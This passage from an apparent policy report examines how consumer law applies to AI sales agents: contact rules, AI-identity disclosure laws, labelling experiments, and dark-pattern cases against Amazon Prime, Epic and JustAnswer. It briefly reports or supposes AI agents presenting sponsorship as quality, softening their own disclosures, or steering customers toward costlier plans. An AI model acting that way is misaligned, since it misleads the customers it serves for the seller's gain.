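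The objection about jobs is more concrete. Morocco's employment minister said in March 2026 that the French law put 40,000 to 50,000 call-centre jobs at risk, because France provides more than 80% of the industry's revenue, according to Corbet. The minister made this forecast five months before the law took effect and had reason to stress the danger. But jobs could be lost even if unwanted calls continue, because lawful call centres will follow the law while fraudsters ignore it. Supporters can answer that consumers should not have to accept unwanted calls to keep the callers employed. Cheap AI agents may threaten the same jobs even without the law.

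Finally, sellers say that uninvited approaches tell people about goods they would not otherwise find. This argument was stronger in 1931, when a family far from a city had few shops within reach. It still partly holds for energy and broadband, where many customers overpay because they never look for a cheaper supplier. Mandy, the customer in Victoria, got a better deal from her old supplier only because a salesman had knocked on her door. There seem to be no good figures on how many people gain from uninvited approaches, or on how much the Do Not Call Registry reduced sales, so it is unknown how much is lost by restricting them.

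### Four ways an AI agent can start a sale

Lawmakers wrote these rules for door-to-door and telephone sales, and the rules apply unevenly to AI agents. The table covers only rules on sellers starting a conversation. The general bans on deceptive, unfair and aggressive practices apply in every case.

| How the sale starts | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper opens a chat to ask about a product | No rule on the approach | No rule on the approach |
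| A chat window opens by itself on the trader's website | No rule on the approach | Unlawful only if the contact is persistent and unwanted |
| The agent phones the consumer | Written consent for sales calls with an AI voice | Prior consent for automated calls; France also requires it for human callers, with exceptions |
| The agent sends a text or email | Limits on texts to registered numbers and on automated texts; email allowed until the recipient opts out | Prior consent, except for similar products offered to existing customers |
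| The agent adds a pitch to a conversation about something else | On the telephone, a duty to disclose some sales pitches; no specific rule for chat | No general rule on the approach |

**A chat the shopper opens** is the least troubling. Someone who asks an agent to recommend a lamp has invited a sales conversation, so a rule against unsolicited approaches does not apply.

**A chat window that opens by itself**, such as the one Javo uses to greet visitors, is like a shop assistant who walks up to a customer. The customer chose to come in and can ignore the assistant. Australia's doorstep rules don't apply because nobody has visited or phoned the customer. The EU's list of practices that are always unfair includes "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, email or other remote media. A window that opens once is unlikely to qualify, but one that keeps reopening after the customer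 closes it might.

**An outbound call or message** most closely resembles older sales methods, and the law covers it best, though US law is weaker on texts. Wilson Sonsini's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* notes that the FCC treats text messages as calls, but a written message has no artificial voice, so the rule on artificial voices doesn't cover it. The separate consent rule for automated texts depends on whether the sender uses an autodialer, which the law defines as equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. The Supreme Court read that definition narrowly in 2021, so software that messages a company's own customer list will often fall outside it. The FCC's requirement that carriers block certain suspicious texts doesn't cover WhatsApp or iMessage.

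**A pitch inserted into another conversation** mostly falls outside the rules on how sellers may approach customers. The broadband customer received such a pitch after she contacted the company herself, and it was already her supplier. In France, the company could lawfully have phoned her without her consent to offer a faster plan, because the offer related to her existing contract. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule requires a seller who offers something extra after an initial transaction in the same phone call to disclose promptly that the purpose is to sell. That rule covers phone calls, so the company had no such duty in its written chat with her.

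### What carries over to an AI seller

Consent rules suit AI agents that call or message people, and they may work better against ordinary traders than the robocall figures suggest. Illegal callers survive by hiding from regulators, which a broadband company with millions of customers can't easily do. For a pitch inside a service chat, Australia's duties on doorstep sellers are a better model. The agent would first deal with the customer's problem, then say that it has something to sell and ask whether she wants to hear about it. If she declined, it could not raise the offer again through any channel for 30 days. This would be a small burden on the company. Lawmakers would also have to stop the company from getting around the rule by collecting consent in advance. An agent that asked for permission to send offers at the end of every repair could soon have it from most customers. France's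 requirements to name the product, limit the duration and prove consent would help, and the law could forbid the agent to ask again after a refusal.

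## Does disclosure weaken the pitch?

A disclosure mandate lets the seller make its pitch but requires it to include a fact it might rather leave out. Lawmakers like the approach because it costs businesses little and takes no product off the market. In the broadband customer's chat, the company could have told her that she was talking to an AI, that the company had instructed the AI to suggest the faster plan, and that the plan would cost her $180 more over twelve months.

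Each fact would help her in a different way. Knowing that the speaker is an AI might make her question its judgement, or feel freer to refuse because she can't offend it. Knowing about the instruction would let her discount the advice, as diners discount a waiter's praise for the most expensive wine. Knowing the total cost would help even if she trusted the agent completely, because she could weigh $180 against fewer frozen video calls.

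### Telling buyers that the seller is an AI

The best-known evidence on this disclosure predates modern chatbots. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, analysed sales calls offering loan renewals to more than 6,200 customers, who were randomly assigned to a chatbot or a person. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

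If customers still reacted that way, a one-sentence disclosure at the start of a chat would ruin most AI sales pitches. But the study contained signs that the reaction would fade. It was weaker among customers who had experience with AI, and far more people have that experience now than in 2019. It was also weaker when the chatbot disclosed late in the conversation that it was a bot, presumably because customers had by then heard it do the job.

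Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model. In Tannenbaum's trial, agents that introduced themselves as "an AI shopping assistant" sold about as well as human chat staff, which would be surprising if disclosure still cut sales by 80%. But the trial had no comparison group in which agents hid that they were AI, so it can't measure the effect of disclosure. Its visitors had also chosen to visit a shop, while Luo's customers had answered a sales call.

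Three recent experiments tested AI labels directly, though none involved a purchase. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated their support on a 100-point scale before and after. Everyone talked to the same model under the same instructions, and only the on-screen notices differed. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as AI. The experiment was large enough to rule out the notices changing this increase by more than 3.7 points in either direction.

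The label failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those shown no label wrongly remembered seeing one. People who take online surveys probably recognise a chatbot more easily than the average broadband customer does, but the difference would have to be large to change the conclusion.

The other two experiments had similar results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages on policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between those labeled as written by an AI, those labeled as written by a human expert and those with no label. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*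 (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

An identity notice may still matter on the telephone, where a good synthetic voice can pass for a person. It can also prompt a customer with a complicated problem to ask for a human, which is useful even if the notice doesn't weaken the pitch.

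### The laws on AI identity

California, Utah, Maine and the European Union all have laws that can require an AI sales agent to identify itself as an AI. The laws differ mainly in what triggers the duty.

| Law | Applies since | When the duty arises | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | A business hides that a bot is a bot in order to deceive someone about the content of its messages and win a sale | $2,500 per violation |
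| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | May 2024, amended in 2025 | A consumer clearly asks whether they are talking to an AI; licensed professionals must disclose unasked in some high-risk conversations | $2,500 per violation |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | A reasonable consumer could mistake the chatbot for a human | $10,000 for an intentional violation |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | An AI system interacts directly with people, unless its nature is obvious | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

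California's law is the oldest and applies most narrowly. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains that the business must intend to mislead the customer about the bot's identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages. An agent that poses as a human but describes the broadband plan accurately therefore might not violate the law. The law also defines a bot as an "automated online account", which fits a fake Twitter account better than a chat window on a company's own website.

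Consumers can't sue under the California law, so enforcement depends on public officials. The attorney general can seek fines under the state's general unfair competition law, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The legislature expected little enforcement. ABTL (2019), a publication for business trial lawyers, cites an official estimate that enforcement would cost tens of thousands of dollars, less than the cost of one full-time lawyer. There seem to have been no public cases under the law.

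The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed the requirement of intent, made bots answer truthfully when asked, and added an express penalty. In support, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited a mock call for a dermatology office in which journalists easily got Bland AI's customer-service bot to agree to hide from a patient that it was an AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a duty covering every chatbot, deceptive or not, would violate free speech. The committee replied that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules, but the bill stalled in August 2025.

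Maine's test is easier for an enforcer to meet because it doesn't depend on what the business intended. Utah relies mostly on consumers to think of asking whether they are talking to an AI. Neither state seems to have announced a penalty.

The EU has the broadest duty to identify chatbots. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not postpone it. The package delayed only one Article 50 duty, the duty to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market (Mondaq, 2026). The duty to identify a chatbot falls on its provider, which the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. A broadband company that commissions an agent and puts its own brand on it is therefore a provider, but one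 that uses a vendor's branded agent may not be.

National authorities handle most of the enforcement, and their powers took effect on the same day as the disclosure duty, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Four months later, they do not appear to have announced any fines.

The European Commission (2026) explains in non-binding guidelines what a notice should contain. The word "assistant" is not enough on its own, so an agent introduced only as "Maya, your assistant" would fail. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but reminders are probably necessary in riskier conversations, such as those about insurance, financial advice and complaints. An agent should also disclose on whose behalf it acts. That would tell the broadband customer that the agent works for the company, but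 not that the company wants her on the faster plan.

### Telling buyers what the seller wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested disclosing the chatbot's aim. A third group saw the AI label and a card quoting the chatbot's actual instructions, which covered the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and its orders to conceal that it was persuading. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. These participants also argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

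This is the strongest recent evidence that disclosure can weaken an AI's pitch, but the effect might be smaller in a shop. The researchers chose issues on which people had proved easy to persuade. They also disclosed everything on one card, and the order to conceal the goal may have alarmed people more than the goal itself. Participants had no money at stake. Those in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues had a little, and a "Sponsored" label and a warning made no significant difference there.

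The chatbot in the policy experiment also didn't know which notice people had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments. Human advisers do adjust their advice, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students guessed the value of coins in a jar after seeing it briefly and getting a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Advisers who were paid more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

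The guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the exaggeration. Their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 for guessers who didn't know, and they earned less. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, or because they feel it is acceptable to mislead people who have been warned.

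An AI sales agent can learn to behave the same way without any sense of fair play. If a company trains its agent on conversations that included a disclosure, the training will favour replies that sold the product despite it. Even without such training, some of Salvi's chatbots presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. An experiment with a fixed chatbot may therefore overstate how much a disclosure would protect buyers from an agent that has been retrained for a year.

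Customers may feel less pressure to accept a machine's pitch than a person's. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to comply, because refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A customer in a chat window already decides in private and is unlikely to worry much about insulting the software.

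Disclosing a seller's pay can also lead buyers away from a good deal. In 2004 the FTC economists James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo tested a proposed notice of how much a mortgage broker would earn from a loan. More than 500 recent mortgage customers compared a broker's loan with one from a direct lender, which would not have to give such a notice. When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90% of those who saw only the loan costs correctly identified it as cheaper. Among those who also saw the broker's pay, roughly two thirds did, depending on the wording. Many apparently treated the payment as an extra cost, although the loan's price already included it.

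That result supports the objection that any disclosure of intent weakens honest pitches along with dishonest ones. If the broadband customer needs the faster plan, a notice that the company wants to sell it to her might lead her to refuse something worth $15 a month.

### When the law requires a sponsorship label

In the United States, the duty to label advertising comes mainly from section 5's ban on deception. A business must make clear that a message is an advertisement if reasonable consumers would otherwise take it for independent content, and an endorser must reveal a payment that the audience would not expect. The closest precedent for sponsored advice is the FTC's case against LendEDU, a comparison website. In 2020 LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle charges that it had sold places in its rankings of student loans and other financial products while telling readers they were objective.

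EU law bans showing search results without disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. Businesses must also disclose the main factors that determine how a chatbot ranks offers, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. These rules would cover a shopping assistant that lists one manufacturer's lamps first for a fee.

The specific labelling rules fit the broadband company poorly, because nobody paid it to recommend its own plan and customers already expect a company to promote its own products. But a customer would not expect the agent to check her line, ask about her household, and then give the recommendation it is instructed to give everyone who complains about speed. The labelling rules don't require the company to disclose that instruction, so an enforcer would have to argue under the general law that the questions created a false impression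 of individual advice.

Advertising labels are harder to design for a chatbot, even where the law requires them. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang et al., 2024) reports an experiment with 179 people in which a chatbot worked personalised advertisements into its answers. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements, and some tried to change their advertising settings by asking the chatbot rather than clicking on the disclosure. A label beside the conversation is therefore not enough if the agent can't answer questions about it.

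### Telling buyers what the deal costs

The model for cost disclosure is the US Truth in Lending Act, which took effect in July 1969. Lenders must state the total finance charge in dollars and an annual percentage rate that they all calculate the same way. Whitford (1973), in *The Functions of Disclosure Regulation in Consumer Transactions*, considered the Act a good test of disclosure in general. The vast majority of lenders had substantially complied within months, so if disclosure failed, noncompliance could not be the reason. The true rates were also higher than most borrowers had assumed, and people usually pay more attention to price than to other terms. Critics still argued that such laws were almost useless because buyers either did not learn the information or did not use it.

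One reason is poor presentation. In a second study, published in 2007, Lacko and Pappalardo gave more than 800 mortgage customers either the forms then in use or a clearer prototype, and asked them about the loan. People answered 61% of the questions correctly with the existing forms and 80% with the prototype. The study didn't test whether this better understanding led people to choose better loans.

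In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) printed different information on the envelopes that held borrowers' cash at shops in a national payday loan chain, then measured what the borrowers did. Payday loans are small, expensive loans meant to be repaid from the borrower's next wages, but borrowers often renew them and pay a new fee each time.

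One version of the envelope showed the total fees on a $300 loan, which were $45 for two weeks but $270 if the borrower kept renewing for three months, while the same debt on a credit card would cost about $15. Over the next four months, people who got this envelope were about a tenth less likely to take out another payday loan than people who got a plain one. An envelope that compared annual interest rates had a weaker effect, too small to distinguish from chance.

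A reduction of a tenth is modest, but it took only some printing on an envelope, and it occurred among people who were taking out real loans and needed the money.

### Why some disclosures changed decisions

The timing of a disclosure may affect how well it works. The payday borrowers got the information after one loan and before the next, so they could use it without backing out of anything and with no clerk arguing the other side. A notice at the start of a sales chat comes too early in one respect, because the customer doesn't yet know what the agent will recommend. By the time she hears about the faster plan, she may have forgotten the notice or may not connect it with the advice. This explanation is plausible but not established, because few experiments vary the timing while keeping the wording fixed. Luo's chatbot experiment did, and the late notice helped the seller.

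**Concreteness.** The envelope with the total in dollars worked better than the one with interest rates, and the card that quoted the chatbot's instructions worked better than the label that said only "AI". Ibrahim and colleagues tested something in between, a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warning lowered people's trust in the chatbot a little but had no clear effect on how right they thought they had been in their quarrel, or on their plans to apologise. The results still allow for a small effect, and people may defend their own conduct more stubbornly than their opinion of a policy. But the warning was also less concrete than the quoted instructions, which described what the chatbot was about to do in that conversation.

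The mortgage experiment shows that disclosing a precise number can still do harm. Disclosing the broker's exact pay drew attention away from the cost of the loan, which mattered more.

Disclosure may work better when customers have an easy alternative. Luo's customers could turn down the renewal by ending the call. Most payday borrowers had no option that easy, and a comparison with credit cards is of little use to someone whose card has reached its limit. That may be why so many of them kept borrowing. In the British car insurance market, dealers had to tell customers that other firms sold the same cover, but few customers switched, perhaps because finding another seller still took effort.

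In a chat, the trader can let the customer get an alternative by sending one message. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the most effective of four short user requests reduced sponsored recommendations to zero in the two OpenAI models tested. A disclosure could suggest such a request, or the trader could offer a button that shows every plan in one table.

### If most buyers ignore it

Supporters of disclosure also argue that it can work when few buyers read it, because a required statement gives enforcers something to check. Proving that an agent's tone was biased means examining many conversations and arguing about each, but anyone can see whether a notice appeared. If a company states that its agent recommends the cheapest suitable plan and its records show otherwise, the company has made a false claim. The FTC's complaint against LendEDU rested on that kind of contradiction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr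 note that the honesty of a disclosure of purpose depends on the business that writes it, and they argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Disclosure may also help rivals. According to Whitford, supporters expect some buyers to shop more carefully once they have the facts. Sellers would then have to compete on the terms they disclose, and everyone would get a better deal, including people who never read the disclosures. Suppose a fifth of a broadband company's customers compare total costs. If the company must offer everyone the same price, the risk of losing that fifth may be enough to make it lower the price.

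An AI sales agent weakens this argument because it can often tell which customers are comparing offers. A customer who mentions a competitor's price gets the discount, while one who asks only about frozen video calls pays full price, so careful shoppers protect only themselves. The competition argument is strongest where the trader can't vary its offers between conversations.

A company that must publish its instructions might also write better ones, because businesses care about their reputation and participants in the policy experiment judged the campaign more harshly after reading its instructions to the chatbot. But the company could replace a blunt instruction with a vague one, such as "help customers get the most from their connection". It could also delete the instruction and let training on sales records produce the same behaviour. A rule that requires companies to disclose only their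 instructions would not reveal that behaviour. A better rule would require the company to state what the agent does, for example that it recommended a more expensive plan to 85 of the last 100 customers who reported slow video.

More disclosures are not always better. The European Commission's guidelines warn of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see everywhere. Quoting a chatbot's instructions could become less effective in the same way once every website does it. A notice can also help the seller respond to a later complaint by saying that the customer knew.

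### What carries over to an AI seller

A useful disclosure would come in parts, each when the customer can use it. In its first message, the agent would say that it is an AI and that it sells for the broadband company. Just before the recommendation, the customer would read that the company suggests the faster plan to nearly everyone who reports slow video. Before agreeing, she would see that the plan costs $15 more a month, or $180 over the contract, next to equally prominent buttons to keep her current plan or compare all plans. The travel customer would see what he will pay after his three half-price months. The trader's software should insert these statements in fixed wording, because a model that writes its own disclosure can learn to soften it. The agent should answer questions about the statements truthfully but not use them in the pitch. On the telephone, it would read them aloud.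 No published experiment seems to have tested such a sequence on real purchases, but a trader could do so cheaply by showing the statements to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two groups buy and later cancel.

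## What have dark-pattern cases achieved?

A disclosure helps only the customers who notice it, and the company that designs the screen largely controls how many do. Enforcers have therefore brought dark-pattern cases, in which they try to prove that the layout, wording or order of the screens misled or obstructed customers. A company can lose such a case even if every relevant fact appeared somewhere on the screens.

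### How much a screen can change

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered nearly 2,000 American adults an identity-theft protection service that would be free at first and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The participants didn't know the service was fictitious. Each saw one of three versions of the offer, chosen at random.

| Version | What a participant had to do to refuse | Share who accepted |
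|---|---|---|
| Plain | Press "Decline", which stood next to "Accept" | 11.3% |
| Mild | Pass over a recommended "Accept" button, choose "Other options", state that they did not want to protect their data, and give a reason | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | Do all of that, then sit through timed pages about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded final question | 41.9% |

The higher price put hardly anyone off. In a second experiment, the researchers tested the tactics separately. Hidden terms, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act now had no detectable effect.

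Only the aggressive version made people angry, even though the mild one more than doubled acceptance. A company can therefore use mild dark patterns without losing much goodwill, and a regulator that relies on complaints will tend to find aggressive ones first. Less educated participants were significantly more likely to give in to the mild version, a difference that a legal test based on the average consumer can miss.

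Nobody in these experiments paid anything, and some who accepted might have cancelled before the first charge. Many probably would not have cancelled, though, since few doorstep buyers used their right to do so.

### The three duties in US law

The main US statute on subscription traps is the *Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act* (U.S. Code, 2010), or ROSCA. Congress passed it in December 2010, partly to stop sellers who got customers' card details from another online shop. Its findings describe how these sellers enrolled people through free trials and then kept charging them until they cancelled.

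ROSCA covers auto-renewing subscriptions and other negative options that businesses sell online. Under the U.S. Code's *Negative option marketing on the Internet* (2020) and the rest of the Act, the seller must:

- disclose all the important terms clearly, in text, before taking the customer's billing details
- get the customer's express informed consent before charging them
- provide a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

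ROSCA doesn't define "simple". An FTC rule would have imposed more detailed duties, but a federal appeals court set it aside in July 2025 before it took effect. The ruling left ROSCA unchanged, according to Revision Legal's *Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act Updates*.

Breaking ROSCA counts as breaking an FTC rule, so a company that does it knowingly risks civil penalties on a first offence. The FTC can also ask a court for refunds, which have been much harder to win under section 5 alone since a 2021 Supreme Court decision.

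### How people joined Amazon Prime

The largest ROSCA case concerns Prime, Amazon's membership programme for fast delivery and video. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) put the price at $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and annual revenue from these fees at $25 billion. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their knowledge.

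Most people joined Prime while paying for something else. Shoppers who pressed "Continue" at the checkout landed on a page they could not skip. In one version from 2018, a large orange button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" started a Prime trial that would turn into a paid subscription. To refuse, shoppers had to click a small blue link labelled "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print at the bottom. Shoppers who pressed the orange button joined Prime even if they then abandoned their order.

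On another page, Amazon preselected the fastest delivery option, which also started a Prime trial. The final order total left out the cost of Prime. People who wanted only Prime Video, a cheaper streaming service, got the full membership unless they noticed a grey "Change" button and switched plans.

None of these pages contained an outright lie about the price. A shopper who read everything could have refused Prime each time, but someone buying batteries has little reason to study a delivery page.

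### How they left

Amazon called its cancellation flow Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. It launched in 2016, and until April 2023 an American customer on a computer had to go through it as follows:

1. The customer found the Prime page, opened a menu and pressed "End Membership". This ended nothing and led to the first of three more pages.
2. The next page reviewed the customer's "journey with Prime" and invited them to start watching or shopping. Clicking any of those links took them out of the process.
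3. After pressing "Continue to Cancel", the customer saw a save offer, such as a lower price for paying annually, and a warning about the benefits they would lose.
4. After pressing "Continue to Cancel" again, they reached a page with five choices. Only the last one, "End Now", ended the membership immediately.

Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling took at least six. The FTC alleged that Amazon judged the cancellation process by how many cancellations it prevented. A group of Amazon staff reported that some customers stopped partway through because they thought they had already cancelled. Such customers will not try again until they notice another charge.

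Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites leaked documents showing that Prime cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced its Iliad cancellation process. Before-and-after figures for dark patterns are rare, but this one is hard to interpret because some customers may have decided to stay when they saw the benefits or the discount, and other changes to Prime may also have affected cancellations.

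### What Amazon's tests found

Because the penalties depended on what Amazon knew, the FTC relied heavily on internal documents. They describe a long dispute between the Prime team, which Amazon judged largely by its number of subscribers, and a separate design team, judged partly by how many customer frustrations it removed.

In 2018, Amazon tested clearer Prime sign-up pages on a small share of its American customers. It labelled the orange button "30-day FREE trial" and the link to refuse simply "No Thanks", and it showed the price outside the small print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime team ended the project. In June 2019, a senior vice president told staff to improve the process "while not hurting signups".

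Amazon introduced similar changes for American customers in September 2020. By November, it was clear that the changes would make Prime miss its financial goals, and in December two executives decided to restore the old design. A 2021 document warned of a "shock to business performance" if the company made signing up clearer.

The public version of the complaint blacks out the size of each fall in sign-ups. The falls alone also don't show how many people had joined by accident, because a duller button might put off some who would have enjoyed Prime. Neil Lindsay, who ran the programme, reportedly argued that people who joined unknowingly would see how good Prime was and stay. But Amazon had better evidence than sign-ups, because it surveyed people who cancelled, and some said they had never meant to join. It also studied customers who phoned to report an accidental sign-up, and found that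 some had been paying for a year.

These documents helped the FTC because they showed employees describing the problem and executives choosing not to fix it. When it announced the settlement, the FTC quoted one remark that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world". Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and a spokesperson had called them false when the FTC first sued in June 2023.

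### The ruling and the settlement

Judge John Chun decided part of the case on 17 September 2025, before the trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), he found that ROSCA applied to Prime and that Amazon had broken it by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the important terms. He also found that the two executives still in the case had the authority to control how people joined and left Prime. Goodwin's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that he rejected Amazon's argument that ROSCA was too vague to enforce.

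The violation he found concerned the order of events, which is much easier to prove than manipulation, so he did not have to decide how an ordinary shopper would understand the orange button. That question and the dispute over whether Iliad was "simple" were left for the jury, but the parties settled on the fourth day of the trial. The case therefore set less of a precedent on manipulative design than its size suggests.

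Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. For ten years, it must also follow specific rules for selling Prime in the United States:

- The page must have a clear option to refuse, without wording such as "No thanks, I don't want free shipping".
- The button to join must mention Prime, and the sign-up page must show the price and state that the membership renews.
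- Customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, by a process that isn't difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming.

The order doesn't cover Amazon's other subscriptions, such as its audiobook service Audible, although the FTC had alleged that they used similar designs. The independent supervisor checks only the refunds. The FTC checks the sign-up and cancellation screens using Amazon's sworn reports, the agency's own undercover shoppers, and the copies Amazon must keep of every distinct page.

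### Money returned and money taken

The original order capped refunds at $51 per person. People who had used no more than three Prime benefits in a year received the money automatically, while those who had used up to ten had to file a claim. Requiring claims was a poor way to reach people who had not noticed a monthly charge.

The deadline for claims passed in July 2026. By September, Amazon had issued more than $845 million in refunds, according to the FTC, which was still below the $1 billion minimum the order required. A revised order in September made all remaining refunds automatic, extended them to people who had used up to 20 benefits, and raised the cap to $200. Lake notes in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that extra payments of up to $149 will go only to people who have already accepted a refund, and only if accepted refunds total less than a set threshold by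 February 2027.

The FTC called the $1.5 billion "full relief" for an estimated 35 million people. That is about $43 each, or less than three months' fees at $14.99, which may be enough if most people noticed the charge quickly. But someone who paid the earlier price of $12.99 for a year lost about $156, and the original cap would have returned a third of that.

Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement was about a tenth of one year's revenue from Prime fees. Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members* points out that Amazon takes in that much in sales every 33 hours, and that its share price hardly moved. The comparison with sales is misleading because most of that money goes on goods, wages and delivery. The public documents don't show how much Amazon earned from unwanted memberships over the years, so they can't establish whether the settlement made dark patterns unprofitable.

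### Who made Amazon change?

Amazon says the settlement requires no additional changes, only that it maintain the sign-up and cancellation processes it had introduced in recent years (Ho, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*). The company also said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*).

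If Amazon is right about the changes, the investigation seems to have changed more than the order did. The FTC first demanded documents in March 2021. Amazon dropped two of the disputed checkout designs in late 2022, after a second demand, and replaced Iliad in the United States two months before the FTC sued. The order's main use may be to stop Amazon from returning to less clear pages, as it did in December 2020 when the clearer ones lost it subscribers.

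Consumer groups complained to the European Commission in April 2021 about Iliad, Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, and by July 2022 Amazon had agreed to let members in the EU cancel in two clicks. American customers waited another nine months for a simpler process, but many of them have since received money. Amazon paid no fine or refunds in the EU, so the European approach worked well for people who were about to cancel but didn't help those who had already paid for months they didn't want.

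Neither authority acted quickly. Iliad lasted about six years in Europe and seven in the United States. The court issued its order nine years after Iliad launched, and some refunds will arrive in the eleventh year.

### Other cases against subscription and payment designs

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC alleged that inconsistent button layouts led players to buy items by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. It also alleged that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The first refunds went out two years after the settlement, and by mid-2025 the total was close to $200 million. Some refunds were for purchases dating back to 2017.

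Cleo AI offers cash advances through an app built around a chatbot. In March 2025, it agreed to pay $17 million over claims that it exaggerated how much money customers could get and how quickly, and stopped people with an unpaid advance from cancelling their subscriptions. The FTC sent refunds in October 2026. The case was about advertising and cancellation rather than how the chatbot persuaded people.

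The FTC sued Uber in April 2025 over its Uber One membership, alleging that it charged people without their consent and that cancelling could take up to 23 screens. Uber replied that most people can cancel in 20 seconds or less. AARP's *JustAnswer Accused of Subscription Traps* reports that 21 states and the District of Columbia have joined the FTC in suing. It also reports that the software company Adobe settled for $150 million in 2026 over hidden termination fees.

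### A chatbot that quoted $5

The FTC's lawsuit against JustAnswer comes closest to a case about selling by conversation. JustAnswer sells access to experts such as lawyers and vets. According to KPBS (2026), people who clicked on an advertisement reached a chatbot called Pearl, which asked about their problem and then sent them a form to join for $1 or $5. The FTC alleges that people who filled in the form also paid a much larger subscription fee immediately, and again every month until they cancelled.

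PPC Land's *JustAnswer trapped consumers in hidden subscriptions* describes one version of the screen. Pearl's messages prominently offered an answer for "$5 (fully-refundable)". Beside them, a payment form stated that the customer would pay the joining fee plus $39 that day, then $39 every month afterwards. Someone who read only the chat would expect to pay $5 but would be charged $44 that day. On a phone, the page scrolled automatically so that the form appeared directly below Pearl's last message about the $5 price.

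The form showed the $39 in bold type, so JustAnswer can argue that customers had the correct price in front of them when they pressed the button. The FTC answers that ROSCA requires clear and conspicuous terms, and that the chat drew attention to a different number. Luguri and Strahilevitz's results support the FTC, since hidden terms were among the tactics that worked best on their participants. A customer who has just described a legal or medical worry to a friendly chatbot may be even less inclined to check its price against the small print.

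Pearl quoted people a price and brought them to the form, but they enrolled on the form itself. The FTC could therefore rely on a fixed screen, as it had against Amazon. Its case would have been harder if Pearl had described the price differently to each customer and taken the card number in the chat.

AARP reports that JustAnswer now displays its price prominently. Like Amazon, the company seems to have changed before any court ordered it to. But the FTC began investigating in 2022 and sued in January 2026, so people could have kept joining through the old form for several years during the investigation.

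### Did other companies change?

New cases have kept coming, which suggests that many companies did not fix their designs after the earlier ones. This is weak evidence, though, because the FTC was also looking harder, and several of the newer cases concern conduct that began years earlier. In 2024, the FTC and consumer and privacy regulators from many other countries checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. About three quarters used at least one possible dark pattern. The check took place about 13 months after the Epic settlement but before Amazon's, and a single check can't show whether the share was rising or falling.

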